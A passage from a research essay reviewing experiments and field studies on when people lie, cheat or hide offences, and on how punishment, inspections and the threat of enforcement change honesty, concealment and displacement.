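Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi note that the die-roll method is related to an earlier design by the psychologist Daniel Batson. In experiments he began publishing in 1997, participants privately assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. Batson gave participants a coin to flip if they wanted to decide fairly.

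About half of the participants tossed the coin. Close to nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the better task, about the same proportion as among those who never tossed it. With honest tosses, only half would have got the better task. If 100 people toss a coin and 90 end up with the better task, about 40 of the 50 who lost must have ignored the result, tossed again or decided afterwards which side counted.

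Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifice that being moral requires. The samples were small, but the pattern appeared in several experiments. Since nobody watched the coin toss, the participants may have been trying to convince themselves as much as anyone else. People who believe they were fair have less to hide and may be harder to catch.

### Lost wallets

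Dice experiments involve small sums and people who know they are in a study. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who didn't know they were being studied, by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and other public places in 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to an employee at the counter, claimed to have found it in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent and contained a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address.

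Employees contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those containing the local equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, the rate rose from 46 per cent without money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger. Americans who predicted the rates in their own country expected them to fall from 73 to 55 per cent as the sum increased.

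Fear of punishment does not seem to explain why money made people more honest. The difference in reporting rates between wallets with and without money did not depend meaningfully on security cameras, bystanders or, in the United States, state laws on lost property. Cohn and colleagues suggest that keeping a fuller wallet feels more like stealing, and people they surveyed agreed. Employees also cared about the owner, since they were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which only the owner could use.

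The employees were not quite unobserved, however, because the assistant knew who had accepted the wallet and could have come back to ask about it. Failing to send an email may also reflect laziness rather than theft. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe* lists a replication in China with mixed results. Email rates were similar to the original study's, but the researchers recovered many more wallets than those rates implied, because some employees had kept them safe without emailing anyone. The original range between countries, from 14 to 76 per cent, may therefore partly reflect different customs about lost property.

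### A rule with no penalty

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people follow a rule when breaking it harms nobody. Online participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light that was initially red. They started with $1 and lost five cents a second. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds. Participants typically earned 35 cents if they waited and 85 cents if they didn't.

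Seventy per cent of participants waited. The share was 58 per cent when they first had to answer questions showing that they understood what waiting would cost them. When the experiment was repeated in a Nottingham laboratory and with other online samples in the United States and Sweden, between 55 and 60 per cent waited.

Gächter and colleagues then asked other people what they would do if different proportions of participants followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it.

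| Response | When told how many others disapprove of breaking the rule | When told how many others follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Follow it if enough others disapprove or follow it | 30% | 31% |
| Always break it | 29% | 34% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

So only about a fifth of people followed the rule whatever others thought or did. In another experiment, participants could see the circles of up to six earlier players. When all six jumped the light, 55 per cent of participants waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody else. Abeler and colleagues, by contrast, changed people's beliefs about how much others lied, but this did not change how much those people lied. Watching others break a rule may influence people more than reading about it, or people may care less about what others do when the rule is against lying.

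The computer recorded every move, so this task measures obedience without a penalty better than it measures unobserved conduct. Some participants may have waited because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Penalties increased obedience less than one might expect. In a version where breaking the rule also cancelled a donation to charity, a 10 per cent chance of losing all earnings had almost no effect, and a 90 per cent chance raised obedience from 62 to 78 per cent.

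The supplement to *Why people follow rules* reports a 2021 repetition of the experiment in which only 25 per cent of participants followed the rule. Gächter and colleagues doubt the result because 60 per cent of the internet addresses looked suspicious and 40 per cent of participants said they had done a similar task before. Their doubt is reasonable, given the other repetitions, but even among participants who said the task was new to them, only 32 per cent followed the rule. Among those who said they had done a similar task, only 15 per cent did, which fits the Zurich finding that people lied more when they came back. But across Abeler and colleagues' 90 studies, people who reported repeatedly claimed less.

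### Pictures of eyes

If people behave better when others can see them, a picture of eyes might have the same effect. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts made this idea famous in 2006 with an experiment on an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when a poster above the box showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

Later results are mixed. Stefanie Northover, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes two meta-analyses she and her colleagues did on generosity. One covered how much people gave in 26 experiments, and the other whether they gave anything in 27. Neither found a significant effect of eyes or similar cues. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, also failed to replicate the effect. Pollet, in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect Across Three "Lost Letter"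 Field Experiments*, reports on 540 letters dropped in Dutch neighbourhoods. Printing eyes on the envelopes did not significantly change how many letters people posted.

Images of eyes might affect bad behaviour more than generosity. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that such images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. It compares this with a 16 per cent reduction in crime from security cameras. That comparison makes the larger figure harder to believe, since only a camera can identify an offender, although the cameras were used against more serious offences. *"Watching Eyes" Triggers Third-Party Punishment* cites an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which images of eyes did not reduce dishonesty.

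Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objects to critics who treat the coffee-room study as a typical psychological finding that failed to replicate, and points to field experiments that support it. He may be right that pictures of eyes deter some offences in some places, but the evidence is too inconsistent to show that they reliably make people more honest. Northover accepts that actually being watched, as opposed to seeing a picture of eyes, does make people more generous.

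### Gods who watch and punish

A god who knows everything would be a more convincing watcher than a poster. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) tested whether belief in such gods is associated with fairer behaviour, using 591 people from eight communities around the world. Each participant had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll, they silently chose a cup. If the die landed on one colour, they were supposed to put a coin in the cup they had chosen, and if it landed on the other, they were supposed to put it in the other cup. As in the mind game, nobody else could know whether they had followed the rule.

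Players divided 30 coins between two cups, one for a distant stranger of the same religion and the other for themselves or someone in their local community. An honest player would put about 15 coins in each. People who considered their god more knowing and more punitive gave more to the distant stranger. Martin Lang and colleagues (2019) extended the research to 2,228 people in 15 societies and found that those who believed in monitoring, punishing gods favoured their own community less. The results for people of other religions varied from place to place.

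These studies compare people who already held different beliefs, so they cannot show that the beliefs made anyone fairer. For example, fair-minded people may imagine stricter gods. If the beliefs do make people fairer, some people behave well when alone because they fear a watcher like Kenge's forest, and they may stop if they no longer believe in it.

### A mixture of motives

Judging by the Zurich figures, at most 39 per cent of first-time participants were honest whatever they rolled, and at most 22 per cent would always have claimed the maximum. The remaining two in five or so lied only partly or only after some rolls. In the traffic-light task, about a fifth always followed the rule, about three in ten followed it if enough others supported it, and a similar share always broke it. The two sets of figures don't describe the same groups, because someone who ignores a pointless traffic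 light may be scrupulous about money. But several studies cited by Abeler and colleagues found that behaviour in die-roll tasks correlates with cheating outside the laboratory.

In both experiments, a substantial minority behaved as virtuous people would, but many others behaved differently depending on the circumstances. Concealment was also common, mostly through lies small enough to be believable. So not everyone cheats whenever it is safe, and people who escape punishment are not necessarily sincere.

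None of this shows that policing produced the mixture. All these participants grew up among people who punish lying and stealing, and there is no unpoliced population to compare them with. The students who falsely claimed five francs presumably had much the same upbringing as those who admitted to rolling a six. An honest student may have inherited a tendency to feel guilt, copied truthful parents or learned from being punished as a child, and we cannot tell which from one roll of a die.

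Comparisons between countries do not show whether social policing makes people honest. Cohn and colleagues found that people returned more wallets in countries with inclusive political institutions and with moral norms that extend to outsiders. Good institutions may make people honest, but honest people may also build better institutions. Neither the institutions nor the norms are a measure of how strictly people punish each other.

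Differences by age don't settle the question either. Gerlach and colleagues found that the chance of lying fell by 0.28 percentage points with each year of age, or about 11 points between the ages of 20 and 60. The 60-year-olds may have lied less because forty more years of other people's disapproval had taught them to be honest, because they grew up with different values, or because they had less use for a few dollars.

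## Does harsher punishment make people lie and hide more?

Nobody could have punished the Zurich students who lied about a die roll, so we can learn little from their answers about how penalties affect lying. To find out, researchers need to compare people who face different penalties for the same offence. Some of the most direct evidence comes from young children, who lie readily but usually badly.

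### Two schools

In 2011, the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in the same West African neighbourhood. At one school, teachers routinely beat children with a stick, slapped their heads or pinched them in front of others, even for forgetting a pencil. Teachers at the other school scolded children or gave them time-outs, and sent them to the principal's office for more serious offences.

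An experimenter played a guessing game with each child, then told the child not to peek at a toy and left the room while a hidden camera recorded. Most children at both schools peeked, according to the University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011). Carol Church reports in an article for the University of Florida that when the experimenter asked the children whether they had peeked, 94 per cent of the peekers at the punitive school denied it, compared with 54 per cent at the other.

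The liars at the punitive school were also more convincing. The experimenter asked what the toy was, which only a child who had looked should know. Young liars often blurt out the answer, but these children more often gave a wrong one or pretended not to know. They kept up the lie as well as six- and seven-year-olds in earlier research. In one study that the news site The Conversation describes, about 80 per cent of liars aged three and four gave themselves away, compared with about 50 per cent of those aged six and seven.

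These figures give a rough idea of how much the adults at each school would find out. Suppose that 100 children at each school peek, and that 50 per cent of the liars at the punitive school and 80 per cent of those at the other give themselves away.

| What the 100 peekers do | Punitive school | Other school |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 6 | 46 |
| Lie and give themselves away | 47 | 43 |
| Lie successfully | 47 | 11 |

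If a principal counted only the children who confessed or gave themselves away, the count would be 53 offenders at the punitive school and 89 at the other. The principal might then conclude that beatings deter misbehavior.

Parents chose the schools, which weakens the comparison. Those who picked the punitive one may have hit their children at home, or may have wanted a strict school because their child already misbehaved. The schools may also have differed in ways other than punishment, and testing more children would not rule this out because there was only one school of each type.

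McGill University describes a related study of 63 slightly older children at two West African private schools with the same contrast in discipline. The families lived in the same neighbourhood, and most parents were civil servants, professionals or merchants. The younger children at both schools did about equally well on tests of executive functioning, the mental skills involved in planning and self-control. If the same was true of Talwar and Lee's children, the better liars were not simply more advanced for their age. Harsh discipline is a plausible explanation for the lying, but a comparison of two schools cannot establish it.

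### Threats and appeals to honesty

Talwar, Cindy Arruda and Sarah Yachison varied the threat of punishment in *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015). They gave 372 children aged four to eight the same temptation to peek at a toy. McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014) reports that 251 of them peeked and 167 of those lied about it. Older children were slightly less likely to peek, but those who peeked were more likely to lie and better at keeping up the lie.

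Before asking, the researchers told some children that they would be in trouble if they had peeked. They also told some that the truth would make the experimenter happy, and others that telling the truth was right and would make them happy with themselves. The table shows roughly how many of the peekers lied, using figures from The Conversation.

| Appeal to the child | No threat of punishment | Threat of punishment |
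|---|---|---|
| None | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| The experimenter will be happy | 50% | 50% |
| Telling the truth is right | 40% | 80% |

The threat alone made little difference, perhaps because so many children lied without it that the rate could hardly rise. But it cancelled the effect of the appeal to conscience. If the peekers were spread evenly over the six conditions, there were about 42 in each, so roughly 17 lied after that appeal without a threat and 33 with one.

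These results support Talwar's conclusion that "punishment does not promote truth-telling". They don't show whether punishment prevents peeking, because the threat apparently came only after the children had been alone with the toy.

### Lies that bring on punishment

Children's lying may also lead parents to punish them more, which makes any link between punishment and lying hard to interpret. A study described by the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) followed 302 families while their children were aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment at seven, such as slapping and spanking, predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine. Neither milder discipline nor ignoring the child predicted more deception.

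In a second Singaporean study, which followed 479 families, 61 per cent of the children cheated at a dart game at age six. Those whose fathers had been strict and controlling a year and a half earlier were more likely to cheat and tended to be more self-critical. The NUS researchers think these children cheat to avoid feeling inadequate. If so, some of them would cheat even when they had no punishment to fear.

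Following families over time helps to show which came first, but it can't rule out other causes. For example, an impulsive parent may hit a child and also pass on that impulsiveness. The Singaporean results make it more likely that harsh punishment encourages deception, because they point the same way as the West African ones and come from a very different place.

### Hiding money from relatives

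Adults hide things too, including money they would be expected to share. In many poor communities, people feel obliged to help relatives and neighbours, and a successful family that gives too little can face harsh sanctions. Jakiela and Ozier (2016), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, measured how much people in 26 Kenyan farming communities would give up to avoid these demands.

Each participant received either 80 or 180 shillings. Everyone knew that half of them had the larger sum, but not which half. They could save the money or invest it, with an even chance of getting back five times the stake or losing it. Some participants had to announce to the others how much they had invested and whether they had won. Their savings stayed secret, so a person with 180 shillings could pass for someone with 80 by investing no more than 80.

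An invested shilling returned 2.5 shillings on average. Someone who invested all 180 could expect 450, while someone who invested 80 and saved the other 100 could expect 300. Hiding the larger sum would therefore reduce expected earnings by a third for someone who would otherwise have invested everything, and by less for a more cautious person.

Jakiela and Ozier found that women with the larger sum were more likely to invest in a way that hid it if they had to make the announcement. This was mainly true of women with relatives in the room. They estimated that women behaved as if others would take about 4 per cent of any visible income, or about 8 per cent when relatives were present. Men showed no similar tendency.

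Other participants could pay between 10 and 60 shillings to avoid the announcement. Of those who could afford it, 30 per cent paid, giving up an average of 15 per cent of their earnings. This is compatible with a "tax" of 4 per cent, because that figure is an average. If three people in ten expected to lose 15 per cent and the rest expected to lose nothing, the average would be 4.5 per cent. Shyness is unlikely to explain the payments, since participants could ask a researcher to make the announcement instead.

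Jakiela and Ozier also cite research on credit cooperatives in Cameroon, where some members went beyond concealing their substantial savings and deceived their relatives by taking out loans to appear short of money.

The Kenyan experiment varied who could see the money but kept the penalty for not sharing it the same. It is good evidence that some people will pay to escape a rule that others enforce, but it does not show that a harsher penalty would make them pay more.

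### Generous under threat

When people can't hide what they do, the threat of punishment may make them behave better. In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) found that people shared more money with another player in rounds where that player could punish them than in rounds where the player could not.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the manipulative personality trait. Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment: Why Do We Conform to Society?* reports that the most Machiavellian gave little or nothing when they were safe from punishment, but just enough to avoid it when they were not. Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, said they seemed to be good at sensing when they might be punished.

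If the aim was to make these people share, the threat clearly worked. It also made them harder to distinguish from generous people, although they had hidden nothing. Anyone who saw only the rounds with punishment would have had little reason to avoid them as partners.

Some participants may have shared more because they thought they should, not only because they feared punishment. Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules* points out that giving the other player the power to punish also changes that player's status, and with it how much it seems acceptable to keep.

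### When penalties work

Whether a penalty reduces cheating depends partly on how often people face it. In 2021, Kinneret Teodorescu and colleagues found that frequent small fines reduced violations more than rare large ones when the expected fine was the same. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. One likely reason is that people who cheat many times without being fined start to ignore the risk.

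Whether people think the rule is a good one also matters. In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2018) tested this with 418 people playing a trust game. An investor could send 4 or 8 units of money to a trustee, who received three times that amount. The investor could also ask the trustee to return at least half of the tripled amount. In some versions, a trustee who ignored the request automatically lost 5 units. This penalty was weak because it was smaller than the 6 or 12 units the trustee had to return to obey.

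Some trustees also learned that most people in an earlier survey thought trustees should return at least half, and others learned that most trustees had done so. The table shows the average share of the money that trustees returned.

| Penalty | Information about other people | Trustee asked for 6 units | Trustee asked for 12 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| No | Most think trustees should return half | 23.7% | 30.5% |
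| No | Most trustees returned half | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Yes | None | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Yes | Most think trustees should return half | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Most trustees returned half | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither the penalty nor the information significantly changed average returns by itself. When obeying was cheap, 77 per cent of trustees returned half if they faced the penalty and knew that most people thought they should, compared with 40 per cent when there was neither a penalty nor information. When obeying was expensive, the same combination had no significant effect. Combining the penalty with information about what most trustees had *done* doubled the share who returned nothing, from 26 to 52 per cent.

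Bicchieri and colleagues explain the first result with a simple model, in which a person feels guilt worth k for every unit gained by breaking the norm. A trustee who holds 12 units can return 6 and keep 6, or return nothing and keep 7 after the penalty. Returning nothing gains only 1 unit after the penalty, but guilt depends on the gain before the penalty, which is 6 units, so the guilt is 6k. The trustee obeys if k is more than 1/6. For a trustee who holds 24 units, k has to be more than 7/12. Without a penalty, k has to be more than 1 in both cases. A weak penalty can therefore persuade people who already feel some guilt to obey, as long as they think there is a norm to break.

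In their explanation of the backlash, hearing what others did lets trustees make excuses. A trustee facing the larger request could decide that the others had obeyed only because they had less to lose. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what trustees told themselves.

The trustees could not hide a refusal, because the computer applied the penalty every time. Those who objected to the request refused it and paid the penalty. So the experiment helps explain when a penalty produces obedience, but it did not test whether people who disobey would rather do so in secret.

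Among adults, appeals to honesty are no more reliable than penalties. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues describe the effects of punishment on dishonesty as mixed. They cite a test of 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game, in which ten of the oaths improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In another experiment they cite, asking people to sign a promise not to cheat had no effect, whether the promise mentioned ethics or possible sanctions.

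### Confess or lie?

Talwar told McGill's Philip Trum that a child who expects a beating might as well "go for broke" and try a lie. A short calculation shows when this is true. Suppose that someone who has broken a rule must either confess and suffer a penalty P, or lie. Others see through the lie with probability q and then add a further penalty L for lying. Lying also causes guilt worth m. The person does better to lie if

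q(P + L) + m < P

or, rearranged, if

q < (P − m) / (P + L)

| Penalty for the offence (P) | Extra penalty for lying (L) | Guilt about lying (m) | Lying pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Never |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 30% |

A little more guilt is enough to prevent lying altogether when the penalty is light, but it hardly matters when the penalty is heavy. Similarly, when Talwar and her colleagues appealed to children's consciences, the appeal reduced lying only if the children weren't threatened with punishment. Telling children that the truth would make the experimenter happy worked even under threat, perhaps because they then expected less punishment if they confessed.

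Children do not calculate like this. If about 80 per cent of three- and four-year-old liars normally give themselves away, many of them lie when they would do better to confess. But the calculation shows that a penalty is likely to produce lies only if it is heavy compared with both the guilt of lying and the extra punishment for it, and the lie has a reasonable chance of success. A school that beats children for forgetting a pencil easily meets the first condition, because it has few ways left to punish a lie more severely.

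The calculation gives another reason to prefer frequent small penalties. By the time someone is deciding whether to confess, the chance of an inspection no longer matters, but the size of the penalty still does, so a smaller fine gives them less reason to lie.

Raising the extra penalty for lying also helps, as the last row shows, but Sanchirico's warning applies because a liar then has more reason to cover up the lie. The alternative, going easy on people who confess, removes the reason to lie but may also weaken the reason to obey, because anyone who breaks the rule can count on a light punishment by admitting it. The 2015 experiment could not measure that effect because the children decided whether to peek before they heard what would happen if they confessed.

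## Do offenders stop, move or hide when enforcement rises?

Unlike the children in Talwar's experiment, adults usually know something about the risks before they break a rule, so tougher enforcement can change what they do. They may offend less. They may offend at another place or time, or by another method, which criminologists call displacement. Or they may carry on as before but take more care to hide it. The number of people caught can fall in all these cases, so a fall is weak evidence of which has happened.

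### What official figures miss

The number of recorded offences is the true number multiplied by the share the authorities find out about. Suppose a town has 1,000 illegal sales a year, and the police record 30 per cent of them.

| What happens next | True number | Share recorded | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Sellers cut back, and the police look harder | 800 | 45% | 360 |
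| Sellers hide better | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Sellers cut back a little and hide better | 900 | 20% | 180 |

In the second row, crime falls by a fifth but recorded crime rises by a fifth. In the third, recorded crime halves although nobody has stopped selling.

The problem is worst for offences that have no obvious victim, such as drug dealing and tax evasion. A burglar who wears gloves hides who he is, but the householder still finds a broken window and can call the police. Researchers can also survey the public about crimes like burglary. Homicide figures are fairly reliable too, because a killing is hard to conceal. Researchers have instead studied victimless offences using undercover shoppers, a firm's customer records, and satellites.

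### The chance of being caught

When Nagin ranks certainty above severity, he means the certainty of being caught, not of being punished afterwards. If the police arrest 20 per cent of offenders, and courts convict half of those arrested and imprison half of those convicted, an offender has a 5 per cent chance of going to prison. Doubling any of the three shares would double that chance, but most of the evidence for deterrence concerns arrest.

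In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about 20 years of economic research on deterrence. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to how severe sentences are.

People can only respond to risks they know about, so other researchers study what offenders believe. A review by the research company NSI (2024) concludes that people's estimates of the risk often affect how frequently they break rules. The perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity.

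Becker's expected penalty treats likelihood and severity as interchangeable, so it does not predict that likelihood deters more than severity. Concealment may partly explain the difference, since a heavier sentence gives offenders more reason to hide. But the same pattern would appear if offenders were impatient or didn't know what the sentences were.

Better hiding is unlikely to explain the effect of police on crimes such as robbery and car theft, because victims can report these crimes even when no one knows who committed them. Displacement is harder to dismiss, because a thief who avoids a patrolled street may be stealing on the next one.

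### Moving round the corner

Hot-spots policing concentrates patrols on the small areas, sometimes single streets, where crime is most common. Researchers have evaluated it in at least 27 randomised experiments and 38 less tightly controlled studies. Of 78 tests in these studies, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, and it was smaller in the randomised experiments.

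In the studies that also measured crime nearby, the surrounding areas benefited on average. Ron Clarke and David Weisburd named this "diffusion of benefits" in 1994, according to an earlier review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. The review also reports that displacement is rarely total. Diffusion could happen because offenders don't know exactly where the extra patrols end.

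A much larger experiment in Bogotá had less encouraging results. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. CEBCP, a research centre on crime policy, reports in its *Micro Places* summary that officers visited the intensively policed streets six times a day for about 15 minutes each time.

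The extra patrols and services had modest effects on the streets that received them, and crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In a 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 per cent. They also found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 per cent across the city. Property crime seemed to move most easily. They suggest that an offender with a lasting motive will go elsewhere, whereas a crime of passion that police prevent may not happen later or in another place. If that is right, patrols are better at preventing reactive violence than planned theft.

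A small study could easily miss this kind of displacement. Suppose extra patrols prevent ten thefts on one street, but thefts rise by an average of half a theft on each of the 20 surrounding streets. The total number of thefts is unchanged, but an increase of half a theft per street is almost impossible to distinguish from chance. If the study used the surrounding streets for comparison, the patrols would even look slightly more effective, because they would seem to have prevented 10.5 thefts. Blattman and colleagues designed their analysis to deal with such spillovers.

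The Bogotá results are a good reason to doubt that nearby areas benefit when the crime is theft in a dense city, where the next unpatrolled street is a minute's walk away. But they are imprecise and come from only one city, so they don't overturn the finding that nearby areas usually benefit. The thefts that moved were not hidden, because victims could still report them, which is how researchers were able to find them.

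### Offending more carefully

In 1975, the sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term restrictive deterrence for cases where the risk of punishment leads people to limit their offending but not stop. A drug dealer might sell on fewer days, for instance, which reduces crime. Or he might sell only to people he knows, which is a form of concealment, although it also means turning away some genuine buyers.

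In 1996 the criminologist Bruce Jacobs published interviews with 40 street dealers of crack cocaine in St Louis. The dealers described how they judged whether unfamiliar buyers might be undercover police, and how they arranged sales so that a search would turn up less evidence. The threat of arrest had changed how they worked. But Jacobs interviewed only people who were still dealing, so he could not tell how many others had given up. He also could not tell how much more these dealers would have sold if they had felt safe.

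Heavy penalties may also encourage offenders to use violence to avoid capture. In the 1990s, 24 US states passed "three-strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on people with previous convictions for serious crimes. In 2001, Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody compared homicide rates across states and years, and estimated that the laws raised homicides by 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and by 23 to 29 per cent in the long run. They argued that someone who already faces decades in prison for a robbery has little more to lose by killing the witness.

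Homicide is well recorded, so hidden offending is unlikely to distort this result. The size of the estimate is harder to believe, because few killings are attempts to silence a witness, and those would have to increase enormously to raise the total by a quarter. Marvell and Moody also found the effect in almost all 24 states, although many of those states hardly ever used their laws. Offenders may have feared the laws anyway, but it seems more likely that something else in those states was changing. The reasoning is sound for the few people who do face the same sentence whether or not they commit murder.

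### Fish under the counter

An experiment in Chile measured both how people hide offending and how much of an apparent fall in offending is due to hiding. Interviews can reveal only the first. The government bans catching or selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. The stock is badly depleted, but many vendors in outdoor markets still sell hake during the ban. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) persuaded Chile's fisheries authority to let them choose at random which vendors its inspectors would visit in September 2015. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

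Vendors move between markets on different days of the week in groups called circuits. The authority inspected 83 of the 106 circuits. It visited them once or twice a week, some on a fixed timetable, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine, and others on varying days. In some areas with inspections and some without, it also ran an information campaign, with letters and posters asking shoppers to respect the ban.

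To measure sales independently, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent 29 "mystery shoppers", mostly women aged 40 to 50, like the typical customer. The shoppers asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. The researchers never told the authority which vendors had sold hake to the shoppers.

The shoppers found that vendors evaded the ban in two ways. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban, an explanation inspectors tended to accept. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that this "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

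The table shows, in percentage points, how much each measure changed the share of stalls selling hake compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign. Standard errors are in brackets. About 43 per cent of vendors in the comparison markets were selling hake before the experiment.

| Measure | Visible fresh hake | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Information campaign only | −13.3 (6.6) | −13.1 (7.4) |
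| Inspections only | −17.8 (8.2) | −13.0 (8.9) |
| Both | −17.9 (7.4) | −13.9 (9.4) |
| Inspections on a predictable schedule | | −6.0 (8.3) |
| Inspections on an unpredictable schedule | | −19.2 (9.4) |
| One inspection a week | | −16.2 (9.0) |
| Two inspections a week | | −7.0 (9.5) |

*The last four rows include circuits that also had the information campaign.*

Judged only by the fish on the counters, inspections appeared to reduce sales by 17.8 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" fish are included, the estimated reduction was 13.0 points, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was concealment. The 13.0 figure is itself uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 30 points to a rise of four.

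Unpredictable inspections did reduce sales, by 19 points after counting the hidden fish, and they worked significantly better than predictable ones. This fits the models of misjudgement, since people who can't tell when cheating is safe do better to obey. Vendors on a predictable schedule could also move their sales. They sold more hake in markets and on weekdays where they had not met an inspector, and were less likely to hide it there. However, the inspectors chose which markets to visit within a circuit, so this comparison was not randomised.

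There was no sign that sales moved to the circuits without inspections. The estimates suggested slightly fewer sales in circuits near an inspected one or supplied by the same fishermen, but they were too imprecise to rule out an increase.

More surprisingly, inspecting vendors twice a week seemed to work less well than inspecting them once. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit teaches a vendor something about how inspectors search. Let v be her gain from selling hake, F the fine, θ her estimate of the chance of an inspection, g the chance that hiding the fish fools the inspector, and c what hiding costs her in lost custom and trouble. Her expected gain is

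- v − θF if she sells openly
- v − θF(1 − g) − c if she hides the fish.

Suppose v is 40, F is 200 and c is 5. At first she puts the chance of an inspection at 30 per cent, and hiding would work only 20 per cent of the time. She would lose 20 by selling openly and 13 by hiding the fish, so she stops selling. After several visits she thinks the chance of an inspection is 50 per cent, but she has learned enough for hiding to work 80 per cent of the time. Selling openly would now lose her 60, but hiding the fish earns her 15, so she starts selling again.

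The difference between one and two visits a week was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The evidence that vendors learned to evade inspections is stronger. Hiding and "freezing" were unusual in early September, but by the end of the month nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas did one or the other. After a fourth visit, almost all did. The share rose partly because open sellers stopped selling hake, but so few vendors hid their fish at first that many of the hiders must have learned to do it during the month.

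Vendors who faced only the information campaign did not hide or "freeze" any hake. A vendor who can hide a fish from an inspector can hardly hide it from her customers. The campaign therefore reduced total sales about as much as inspections did, without encouraging concealment, and the government later expanded it.

### Higher revenue, higher costs

Unlike the Chilean inspectors, who overlooked the cooler, tax officials often know exactly what they can't check. In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms whose declared revenue was lower than other records implied, including purchases reported by their customers, credit-card sales and customs data. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the firms' tax returns before and after the notices. The returns covered earlier years, so firms could change only what they reported, not what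 they had earned or spent.

Most firms did nothing. Between 11 and 19 per cent submitted a new return, depending on the year. Some emailed notices never arrived. Firms also had little to fear, because the authority could prosecute them for ignoring a notice only after delivering it by hand.

Firms that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy if the notice gave the amount that the authority had calculated, and 36 cents if it mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount. Of all the firms that submitted new returns after being given the amount, more than a third matched it exactly. The authority's records were incomplete, so even those that matched it might have had more income to declare.

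These firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Since firms pay tax on profit, almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. For every dollar of revenue that the authority had detected, taxable profit rose by

(1 − 0.96) × 0.93 = 0.037

or less than four cents. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices raised about $2 million. If the firms that submitted new returns had corrected their revenue and left everything else unchanged, the figure would have been about $23 million.

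Some of the added costs were probably real. A firm that wants to look small may leave out both sales and expenses, and 5 per cent of returns from firms that owed tax reported lower costs than their suppliers' records implied. But honest mistakes probably don't explain most of the changes. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue at all, and the item they most often increased was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were likely fake.

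The notices raised declared revenue among the firms that replied, but they brought in very little extra tax. The firms had moved their evasion from a line of the return that officials could check to one they couldn't, which is both displacement and concealment. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar result from the Philippines, where importers switched to another way of avoiding customs duty when the authorities cracked down on the first. One remedy they propose is to let firms deduct only costs that are easy to verify.

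### Clean air every sixth day

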